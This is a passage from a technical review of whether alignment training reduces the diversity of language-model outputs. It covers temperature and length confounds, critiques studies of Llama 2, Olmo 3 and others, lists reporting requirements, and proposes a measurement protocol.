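Raising the temperature can lengthen or shorten outputs, because the stop signal is sampled like any other token. Suppose a model reaches the natural end of an answer, where the stop signal has a probability of 0.95 and fifty other tokens share the remaining 0.05 equally. At T = 1, 5% of answers continue past this point, and at T = 1.5, 34% do. In the middle of an answer, the stop signal is unlikely, so a higher temperature makes it more likely and can cut the answer short.

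Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found signs that a higher temperature lengthens responses. They applied several alignment methods to a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, sampled at T = 0.1 and T = 1.0, and had a larger language model judge whether each response was at least as concise as a reference response. The higher temperature increased diversity under every method and made responses less concise. Conciseness declined most for best-of-N sampling (9.8 percentage points), which draws 16 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, followed by KTO (6.1 points), which learns from responses marked as good or bad. Best-of-N may have declined most because a higher temperature gives the reward model more varied candidates, including long ones that it may score higher. The judge also penalised irrelevant detail, so its ratings are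 only indirect evidence about word counts.

If outputs get longer as the temperature rises, the extra length tends to lower diversity scores based on word repetition or embedding distance, while the more random choice of words raises them. The two effects partly cancel, so the measured gain in diversity can differ between a base model and its aligned version only because the effects cancel to different degrees.

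A small K hides part of the effect of a temperature change. Suppose raising the temperature widens a base model's range from 100 equally likely answers to 1,000 and its aligned version's range from 10 to 20. The true ratio between their ranges grows from 10 to 50. The table shows the expected number of different answers before and after the temperature change.

| K | Base model | Aligned model | Ratio |
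|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.90 → 4.99 | 4.10 → 4.52 | 1.20 → 1.10 |
| 100 | 63.4 → 95.2 | 10.0 → 19.9 | 6.3 → 4.8 |

The gap seems to shrink at both sample sizes, although it has grown fivefold. If different answers are completely dissimilar, mean pairwise distance would also make the models appear to converge, rising from 0.99 to 0.999 for one and from 0.90 to 0.95 for the other.

### Comparisons that start from a fine-tuned model

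Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning reduced both per-prompt and across-prompt diversity when the sample size K and temperature were held constant. Length is probably a smaller problem in their summarisation results than it would be for open-ended requests, because summaries leave less room for long answers. But they started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison excludes any diversity lost at that stage.

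Janiak and colleagues also started from a fine-tuned model and drew 16 responses per prompt. They averaged three scores, based on embeddings, word sequences and whether one response implies another. The average differed little between methods at T = 1. On the embedding score alone, every alignment method scored lower than the fine-tuned model except ORPO, which continues supervised training while it learns from preferences.

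The conciseness ratings help separate the effect of length from an actual loss of diversity. Models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, or with KTO were often less concise than the fine-tuned model, so longer answers may explain part of their lower embedding scores. Models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, tended to be more concise but still scored lower, which is hard to attribute to length.

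Janiak and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that tuning the temperature can largely offset the effect of alignment on diversity. Diversity rose between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0 for the fine-tuned model too, and the gap in the embedding score remained at T = 1.0. Testing their conclusion would require running the aligned models at higher temperatures than the fine-tuned model.

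*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) sampled five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models at a default temperature of 0.7 to 1.0, depending on the model family, and at the higher temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. In one task, the model gave the code of the colour it most associated with each of 199 words. In the other, it chose between two words, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Answers this short leave almost no room for a length effect. The samples were also large, with 150 simulated people each giving two colours for every word.

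The preference-trained model in a pair was usually about as diverse as its partner or less diverse, except among the Gemma models when the temperature changed. In a regression, preference training lowered the colour score by 0.495 points. That is small compared with the human score of 15.82, but all the models scored far below people. In the second task, preference training lowered by 0.079 the estimated probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of a word.

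These results provide little evidence about base models. Most of the models that Murthy and colleagues call "non-aligned" had been instruction-tuned. The only true base model, Llama-2-7B, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues excluded it from both tasks. They also excluded Tulu, an instruction-tuned model, from the colour task for the same reason, which left three complete pairs in that task and four in the other.

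The study's temperature result is also narrower than it first appears. The colour score compares the distance between one person's two answers with the average distance between different people's answers:

score = average over people of |distance within person − distance between people| / √2

A population of people who hold different concepts should score high, because each person's answers will be closer to each other than to anyone else's. Changing only the temperature gives every simulated person the same distribution of answers. At any temperature, two answers from the same person are then as far apart on average as two answers from different people, and only chance differences keep the score above zero. Temperature should therefore have only a small effect, and its coefficient is 0.093, compared with 0.294 for adding different text before the question. A higher temperature doesn't create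 distinct people, but it could still greatly increase the variety of colours.

### Llama 2 before and after post-training

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B, a true base model, with its aligned version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, both at T = 1. In the first of three experiments, each model invented 100 customers and wrote each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

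| Attribute | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Ages | under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | about 80% male | almost all female |
| Average review length | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Clusters of review sentences | 14 | 6 |

The first three rows are good evidence of a loss of diversity. Each answer is a word or a number, so length cannot affect the score, and 100 outputs are enough to show a large difference. If the aligned model still chose evenly among the 16 personality types, a sample of 100 would contain all of them about 97% of the time. The types missing from its sample must be rare or absent in its distribution.

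The aligned model's reviews were about four times as long as the base model's, which complicates the comparison of their sentiment. Mohammadi reports that the aligned model's scores were concentrated near +1, the most positive value, while the base model's ranged from −0.75 to +0.97. The sentiment program, VADER, adds up the scores of a review's words and compresses the total x with the formula x / √(x² + 15). A total of 2 becomes 0.46, and a total of 8, from four times as much equally positive text, becomes 0.90. Length therefore explains some of the concentration near +1. The sentence clusters are better evidence of lost diversity because the analysis compared individual sentences. The aligned model's longer reviews supplied more sentences, which should make new clusters easier to find, but it still had fewer clusters.

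In the second experiment, each model completed the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, with at most 128 new tokens. The average similarity between completions, computed from weighted word counts, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the aligned one. The third experiment measured the entropy of the next token over 100 continuations, of at most 64 tokens, of a sentence about a startup's chief executive. The average was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the aligned one, equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens. The calculation used only the five most likely tokens at each step, which probably hid more of the base model's uncertainty than of the aligned model's, so the true gap may be wider.

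The token limits kept output lengths fairly close in these two experiments, and both models ran at the same temperature without being tuned to look similar. The main weakness is the prompts. Each experiment used only one, so 200 outputs measure the difference precisely for Grace Hopper but reveal little about other subjects. The prompts were also raw text to complete, which is the base model's normal format, whereas developers train the chat version to answer users.

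Mohammadi also tested whether editing the aligned model's text would move it away from its usual answers. He changed "She was" to "She was not" in one of its completions and let the model continue, and it returned to familiar text. He adds that the aligned model fell into these patterns at T = 1 while the base model did not, even at low temperatures, which suggests that training does more than lower the effective temperature. He gives no scores for the low-temperature comparison.

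### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured far more models and prompts. Their 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, following instructions, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They used about 500 prompts for most tasks and drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

Apart from the base model, the 13 versions of Olmo 3 belong to three lines. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then went through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model but was trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, then went through the same two stages. The six RL-Zero models were trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed the mean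 pairwise distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The measured loss depends heavily on which model a comparison starts from. Kirk and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model. A study that did the same with the Think line would have found almost no loss from the later stages, while in the Instruct line it would have found that they removed nearly half of the remaining distance. Instruct's fine-tuning restored some diversity because it started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62%.

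The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the two scores use the same similarities, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The drop in the Vendi score also depends on the number of outputs, K. If all pairs of outputs were equally similar, distances of 0.32 and 0.12 would give Vendi scores of 4.2 and 1.9 at K = 16, a fall of 53%, and 8.0 and 2.5 at K = 100, a fall of 69%. Using 16 outputs therefore probably makes the loss look smaller than a larger sample would.

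Other scores moved much less or in the opposite direction. A score based on logical inference, which the researchers computed for the 12 tasks without code, fell by about 9% for Think and 16% for Instruct. This score compares sentences at the same position in two outputs. Such sentences rarely imply each other even when the outputs make the same points, so a small drop is weak evidence that the ideas stayed diverse.

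In the story-writing result described earlier, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD) more than tripled in the Think line while embedding distance fell. Length and temperature could account for part of that rise in EAD. Stories averaged 704 words across all versions, so 16 of them contain roughly 15,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, EAD then raises the raw ratio of distinct to total single tokens by only about 8%, so a model that wrote longer stories would still score lower. The base model's EAD on stories was 0.36 at its recommended settings and 0.23 at the common ones, probably because base models repeat themselves more at low temperatures.

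### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the mean pairwise distance among all outputs and among only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in distance among correct outputs divided by the fall among all outputs.

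| Task | Base, all → correct | Instruct, all → correct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.135 | 0.078 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.119 | 0.057 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.145 | 0.101 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.333 | 0.154 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.196 | 0.069 → 0.058 | 62% |
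| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.123 | 0.093 → 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss remains after errors are removed. The paper gives somewhat different shares, including only 38% for MBPP, but neither final model's published scores support that figure.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its diversity score for correct programs comes from at most 23 problems, probably easy ones that allow little variety. The aligned models' scores come from nearly all the problems. The other tasks have the same mismatch to a lesser degree, because a prompt counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. If easy prompts allow less variety, the method understates the diversity of the base model's correct answers and therefore the loss of diversity. Comparing only prompts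 that both models answered correctly at least twice would remove this mismatch.

Sequences of 13 tokens from 15% to 30% of HumanEval appear in the four post-training datasets. An aligned model that remembers a solution will give it repeatedly, which also complicates diversity comparisons on this benchmark.

Majority voting provides a check on diversity that doesn't depend on embeddings or length. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4% and the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On algebra, the Think model without its reasoning step and RL-Zero-Math both answered about 49% of problems correctly on the first attempt. Voting added 7 points to the Think model's accuracy and 15 to that of RL-Zero-Math, whose correct answers were twice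 as far apart. In this one pair of models on one task, the higher diversity score went with a gain in accuracy that a user would notice.

Karouzos and colleagues also removed the reasoning step from the Think models to see whether the format caused the narrowing. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their own summarisation scores show a recovery. Without reasoning, the final Think model's distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail, where the base model had 0.28. Summary quality fell steeply. On Reddit posts, a language-model judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so some of the regained variety is probably poor writing.

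### The temperature check

Karouzos and colleagues also measured the base model at its recommended settings, T = 1.0 with a top-p of 0.7. Its mean pairwise distance was 0.368 with these settings and 0.323 with the common settings, which they calculate as an 11% difference. They conclude that temperature cannot account for a loss of 62%.

The check lowers the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, which narrows the distribution, but it also raises top-p from 0.7 to 0.95, which allows more tokens. The effect of temperature alone is therefore probably larger than 11%. The effect also varied by task, from a fall of 32% on MBPP to a rise of 10% on CNN/DailyMail.

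The check does show that the choice of 0.6 did not exaggerate the loss by favouring the base model. Running the base model at its recommended settings while leaving the fine-tuned Think model at 0.6 would increase the loss, calculated from the average distances, from 63% to 67%.

However, no aligned model ran at a higher temperature, and an aligned model may not respond to temperature as the base model does. To match the base model's distance at T = 0.6, the Think model's distance would have to nearly triple, whereas the base model's rose by only 14% when it moved to its recommended settings. A near tripling is unlikely if the Think model resembles the fine-tuned board-game player, which hardly responded to temperature. It is more plausible if the Think model's distribution is only moderately concentrated, as in the four-token example. The closest evidence is the mathematics test by Yue and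 colleagues, in which matching entropy did not close the gap in problems solved.

### The length check

Karouzos and colleagues report lengths averaged over all 13 versions, seven of which are the base model and the RL-Zero models, so we can't tell from them whether the Think model writes more than the base model on the same task.

Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that ignoring length distorts the picture of what fine-tuning does. Their results partly support this claim. Accounting for length turned a fall in entropy into a rise for some stories, but their regression still predicted lower embedding diversity for fine-tuned models at equal length and average entropy per token.

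The earlier model of averaged token vectors gives an idea of how much length could matter in Olmo 3. In that model, going from 100 to 400 tokens lowers the distance by 26%, which could explain a substantial part of a 62% loss but not all of it. It takes a much larger increase, from 20 to 400 tokens, to lower the distance by about 59%, and real encoders should show a weaker effect.

The encoder's input limit may also distort the scores, and the published results allow a rough test of this. Karouzos and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default processes about 290 English words. Average answers were longer than that on seven tasks, including stories. For stories, the encoder would process less than half of a typical output. On the other eight tasks, it would process most or all of a typical answer.

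| Tasks | Think, share of base distance retained | Instruct, share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with answers averaging under 290 words | 30% | 31% |
| Seven with longer answers | 43% | 35% |

Truncation is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss, because it should affect tasks with long answers more, and those tasks show a smaller loss than tasks with short answers. However, the two groups of tasks also differ in subject, and the scores don't rule out a difference in length between the base and aligned models' answers within a task.

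### Which losses hold up

The evidence that a loss of diversity remains under controls is strongest for short answers and next-token uncertainty, and weaker for wording and the total uncertainty of long texts.

| What narrows | Evidence under controls | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Range of short answers, such as names or ages | Large loss in Llama 2 at T = 1 with 100 outputs, where length plays no part | Robust direction, few prompts |
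| Entropy per token | Lower after fine-tuning in all twelve model-task pairs that Cheng and colleagues tested at T = 1 | Robust |
| Distance between outputs in meaning | About 60% lower in Olmo 3 at T = 0.6, and lower at equal length in the Cheng regression | Robust direction, undecided size |
| Variety among correct answers in maths and instruction following | Most of the loss in Olmo 3 remains without the errors | Robust at T = 0.6 |
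| Variety among correct programs | Between 10% and 62% of the loss remains, depending on the benchmark | Undecided |
| Variety of wording | Rises or falls depending on the score, the length and the temperature | Undecided |
| Total entropy of a story | Rose in two of three model families, in one of them by less than the standard error | Undecided |

It is still unsettled how much diversity in meaning is lost, and this matters most to people choosing between a base and an aligned model. A user who can raise the aligned model's temperature needs to know how much of the 60% loss that would recover before the text deteriorates. Olmo 3 would be a good model to test this on, because all 13 versions are public and researchers can run them on their own computers, where every setting takes effect.

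## What a diversity comparison should report

Some of the doubt about Olmo 3 comes from missing figures, such as separate output lengths for the base and aligned versions. The table lists what a study needs to publish for readers to check its comparison.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of each model and the full text of each prompt, including any template around it | The loss depends on which training stages separate the two models, and rewording a prompt can change both length and diversity |
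| Temperature, top-p and every other decoding setting, including provider defaults, with the date of the requests | Models respond differently to the same setting, and providers sometimes ignore, rescale or change settings |
| The number of outputs per prompt (K) and the number of prompts | K biases many scores, and the number of prompts usually determines most of the random error |
| The distribution of output lengths for each model, the token limit and the number of outputs that reached it | Length affects most scores, and two models with the same average can differ in spread |
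| Any text or outputs the researcher removed or cut before scoring, with counts for each model | Removal changes which outputs the score describes |
| The formula, the software version, the word splitter, and the encoder with its input limit | Researchers use the same name for different calculations |
| The quality of the same outputs | Errors and incoherent text add variety |
| Confidence intervals and how the researcher computed them | Pairs of outputs to the same prompt are not independent |
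| The raw outputs | Other researchers can apply a different score or correction |

### Details that change a score

Readers need more than a score's name to reproduce it. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* defines the compression ratio in prose as the compressed size divided by the original size, but its formula divides the original size by the compressed size. The published values are all above 2, so they follow the formula. A researcher who followed the prose would get values below 1, and a higher value would mean more diversity instead of less.

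Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD) has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues recommend a vocabulary size of 30,522, while Karouzos and colleagues use the size of the model's own tokenizer, which is about 100,000 for Olmo 3. For the same pool of 8,000 tokens, Liu's value gives a score about 9% higher than the Olmo 3 value.

How a researcher handles missing answers can greatly change a diversity score. Karouzos and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per output and removed the reasoning before scoring. A model that reaches such a limit while still reasoning leaves no answer to score. Suppose this happens to two of 16 outputs, and the other 14 have a mean pairwise distance of 0.12. If the encoder places an empty text at a distance of 0.9 from every real answer, keeping the two empty texts raises the mean to 0.30. Dropping them avoids this, but the score then leaves out the attempts on which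 the model reasoned longest. Reporting the number of missing answers for each model lets readers judge how much either choice could affect the score.

### Existing guidance

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the paper on the "diversity" software package, advises researchers to report text length beside every score and warns that random samples from one dataset can differ in diversity. It recommends reporting compression ratios, the repetition of long word sequences across outputs, and Self-BLEU together, because these scores correlate only weakly or moderately with one another. All three measure wording or grammar, so a researcher who wants to know whether ideas vary needs another score.

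Schaeffer and colleagues ask for evidence that a score measures what its users claim. They propose having people judge how similar responses to the same prompts are, then testing which automatic score agrees best with those judgments. They argue that no score has passed such a test on the open-ended prompts and at the scale used in current reports of homogeneity. They also recommend comparing model answers with human answers to the same prompts, although human answers are hard to collect. They abandoned a small pilot because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

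### Three papers from 2025

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four aligned versions at two sizes. The models generated random numbers, played games that reward unpredictability, and wrote four-line poems. The aligned models strongly favoured the number 7 and usually lost more often than the base models to an opponent that could see their move probabilities. In all four poetry contests, human judges chose a base model's poem as the most original.

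In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the responses of more than 70 models were. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The main text does not compare base models with their aligned versions. The table covers only the main text, and the full experimental set-up is in an appendix.

| Item | West and Potts | Jiang and colleagues, main text |
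|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Stated, with numerical precision | Stated for 25 models, some with release dates |
| Prompts | Templates stated, but not the exact wording for base models | Examples in the text, full prompt set public |
| Decoding settings | T = 1 without truncation for the games, none stated for the poems | T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9, plus a second run with min-p at T = 2 |
| Outputs and prompts | Stated for each task | 50 outputs for each of 100 prompts |
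| Lengths and token limit | Poems fixed at four lines, no token limit stated | Not stated |
| Removed outputs | Rule stated, no count for each model | Not stated |
| Score | Stated | Stated, with the encoder |
| Quality | Human ratings of pleasantness and preference | Human ratings of responses, but not beside each model's similarity |
| Intervals | None | None for the similarity scores |
| Raw outputs | 30 poems in an appendix | Links to code and data, but some responses available only privately |

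The unreported attempt counts matter most for West and Potts's poems, because they sampled from each model until they had 20 poems of the required length on a topic. If the base model needed 100 attempts and an aligned model needed 21, the poems compared would be a fifth of the base model's output and nearly all of the aligned model's. The unreported temperature matters too, because a base model's poems change a great deal between T = 0.7 and T = 1.

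The lack of intervals is less serious here because readers can do a rough calculation. Each contest had five poems from each of three models. If the models were equally original, the base model's chance of winning all four contests would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But it covers only four topics, and each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons.

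West and Potts also tested whether the base models' higher entropy explained why their random numbers were more evenly distributed. They ran the smaller aligned models at temperatures from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.5 and used the lowest temperature at which entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed. In many cases the aligned model ended up with much higher entropy than the base model, and smaller temperature steps would have given a closer match. West and Potts conclude that the extra randomness mostly produced invalid answers.

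Reanalysis of the Hivemind study has already shown the value of releasing exact prompts and raw outputs. The study's main text gives one prompt as "Write a metaphor about time", but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the released prompt file has "involving" instead of "about". The difference may not matter much, but a researcher repeating the study from the text alone would use the wrong prompt.

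Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses to this prompt formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues privately obtained 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models, and had a language model label the comparisons in each. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in only 3.3%. The published figure used 25 models rather than these 43, so its percentages may differ. Unlike similarity scores alone, the labels also showed that one model, which answered with long lists, supplied 36.8% of all the comparisons. Without it, the number of different images fell from 144 to 78.

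Schaeffer and colleagues show how to report an exception to their sampling settings. They used T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9 for nine of their 15 models but set only the temperature for the six from Anthropic, which advises against setting both. They list the exact model names they sent to each provider, but none includes a date. Their code and responses are available only on request.

Papers on training for diversity need to show that their method does more than raising the temperature would. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* does this well by reporting win rates on two quality benchmarks alongside scores for diversity of meaning and wording, and by comparing models with 8 and 70 billion parameters over a range of temperatures. Its method, DARLING, produced better and more diverse responses than both the starting model and ordinary reinforcement learning.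 Readers also need the response lengths to interpret Distinct-4, the wording score.

### An example protocol for one pair of models

The following protocol compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with its final Instruct version to measure how much training reduced output diversity and how much of the lost diversity a higher temperature restores. Both models are public, so a researcher can set every decoding option, and the Instruct version produces no reasoning step that would have to be removed.

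The researcher uses 300 open-ended prompts. Of these, 200 ask for free text, such as a story or advice, and 100 ask for a short answer, such as a name or a destination. The researcher sets aside 60 at random (40 free-text and 20 short-answer) only for choosing settings, and reports results on the other 240.

Each prompt begins with three worked examples on unrelated topics, which show the base model that it should answer. The free-text examples are about 150 words long, which should also bring the two models' output lengths closer together. The aligned model answers the prompts both in this plain format and in its own chat template, because templates may themselves reduce diversity, as Yun and colleagues (2025) found (cited in Karouzos and colleagues).

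**Sampling.** The main runs use no top-p, top-k or repetition penalty. The base model runs at eight temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and the aligned model at eight from 0.6 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Each range focuses on temperatures where that model is likely to produce usable text, and both include 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

| Run | Models and formats | Prompts | Outputs per prompt (K) | Settings | Total outputs |
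|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sweep | 3 | 300 | 10 | 8 | 72,000 |
| Range of short answers, at T = 1 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Developers' recommended settings | 2 | 300 | 10 | 1 | 6,000 |

With the variances assumed in the earlier example, 160 free-text prompts with ten outputs each give a standard error of about 0.009 for the average distance. Karouzos and colleagues found a gap of about 0.2 between these two models' average distances. The short-answer run needs a much larger K because it measures how many different answers each model can give.

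Both models have a token limit of 2,048. The software cuts an output where the model starts a new question, and the researcher counts these cuts and the outputs that reach the limit. The researcher scores outputs at their natural length, then scores only their first 50, 100 and 200 words. At each word count, the study includes a prompt only if at least eight of each model's ten outputs are long enough, and it reports how many prompts this rule excludes.

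The main diversity score is the mean distance between pairs of different outputs, measured with an encoder that can read 2,048 tokens. Repeating the measurement with a second encoder shows whether the result depends on the choice of encoder. For short answers, the researcher counts the different answers and estimates coverage. Entropy per token is calculated from the models' full next-token probabilities.

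A language-model judge uses a written standard to mark each output as acceptable or not. Because such judges can favour text that resembles their own, two people also mark 300 of these outputs without knowing which model wrote them. They then decide whether the two outputs in each of 200 pairs express the same idea, which tests whether the encoder's distances reflect differences that people notice.

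Eight temperatures, two encoders and four length treatments give 64 possible distance scores for each model and format. The researcher therefore specifies the main comparison before seeing any scores. It is the mean pairwise distance on free-text prompts at T = 1 and natural length, with both models in the plain format.

1. Publish the length distributions and the counts of cut, unfinished and unacceptable outputs for each model.
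2. Compute the main comparison, which measures the total effect of training.
3. Repeat it at the three fixed lengths. If the gap shrinks at all three, differences in length probably explain part of it.
4. Repeat it with only the acceptable outputs, on prompts where both models have at least two. If the gap shrinks, part of the base model's variety consisted of errors.
5. Draw the quality-diversity curves. On the 60 prompts set aside, find the temperatures at which the models have equal quality and those at which they have equal entropy, then compare distances on the other 240.
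6. Compare the number of short answers at equal coverage, to estimate how far training narrowed the range.
7. Compare the aligned model's two formats, then both models at their recommended settings, to show what users of each would get.
8. Resample whole prompts to compute an interval for each difference, and release every output with its prompt, settings and model version.

If the aligned model matches the base model's distance at a higher temperature without losing quality, users can recover the lost variety by raising the temperature. If its quality falls first, the remaining gap measures the variety that changing the temperature can't restore.

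A researcher with about a ninth of this budget could run the base model at T = 1 and the aligned model, in its chat template, at T = 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. Sampling ten outputs for each of the 300 prompts at these four settings takes 12,000 outputs. This would give a first estimate of how much diversity a higher temperature recovers, but it couldn't separate out the effect of the template or show how many rare answers training removed.
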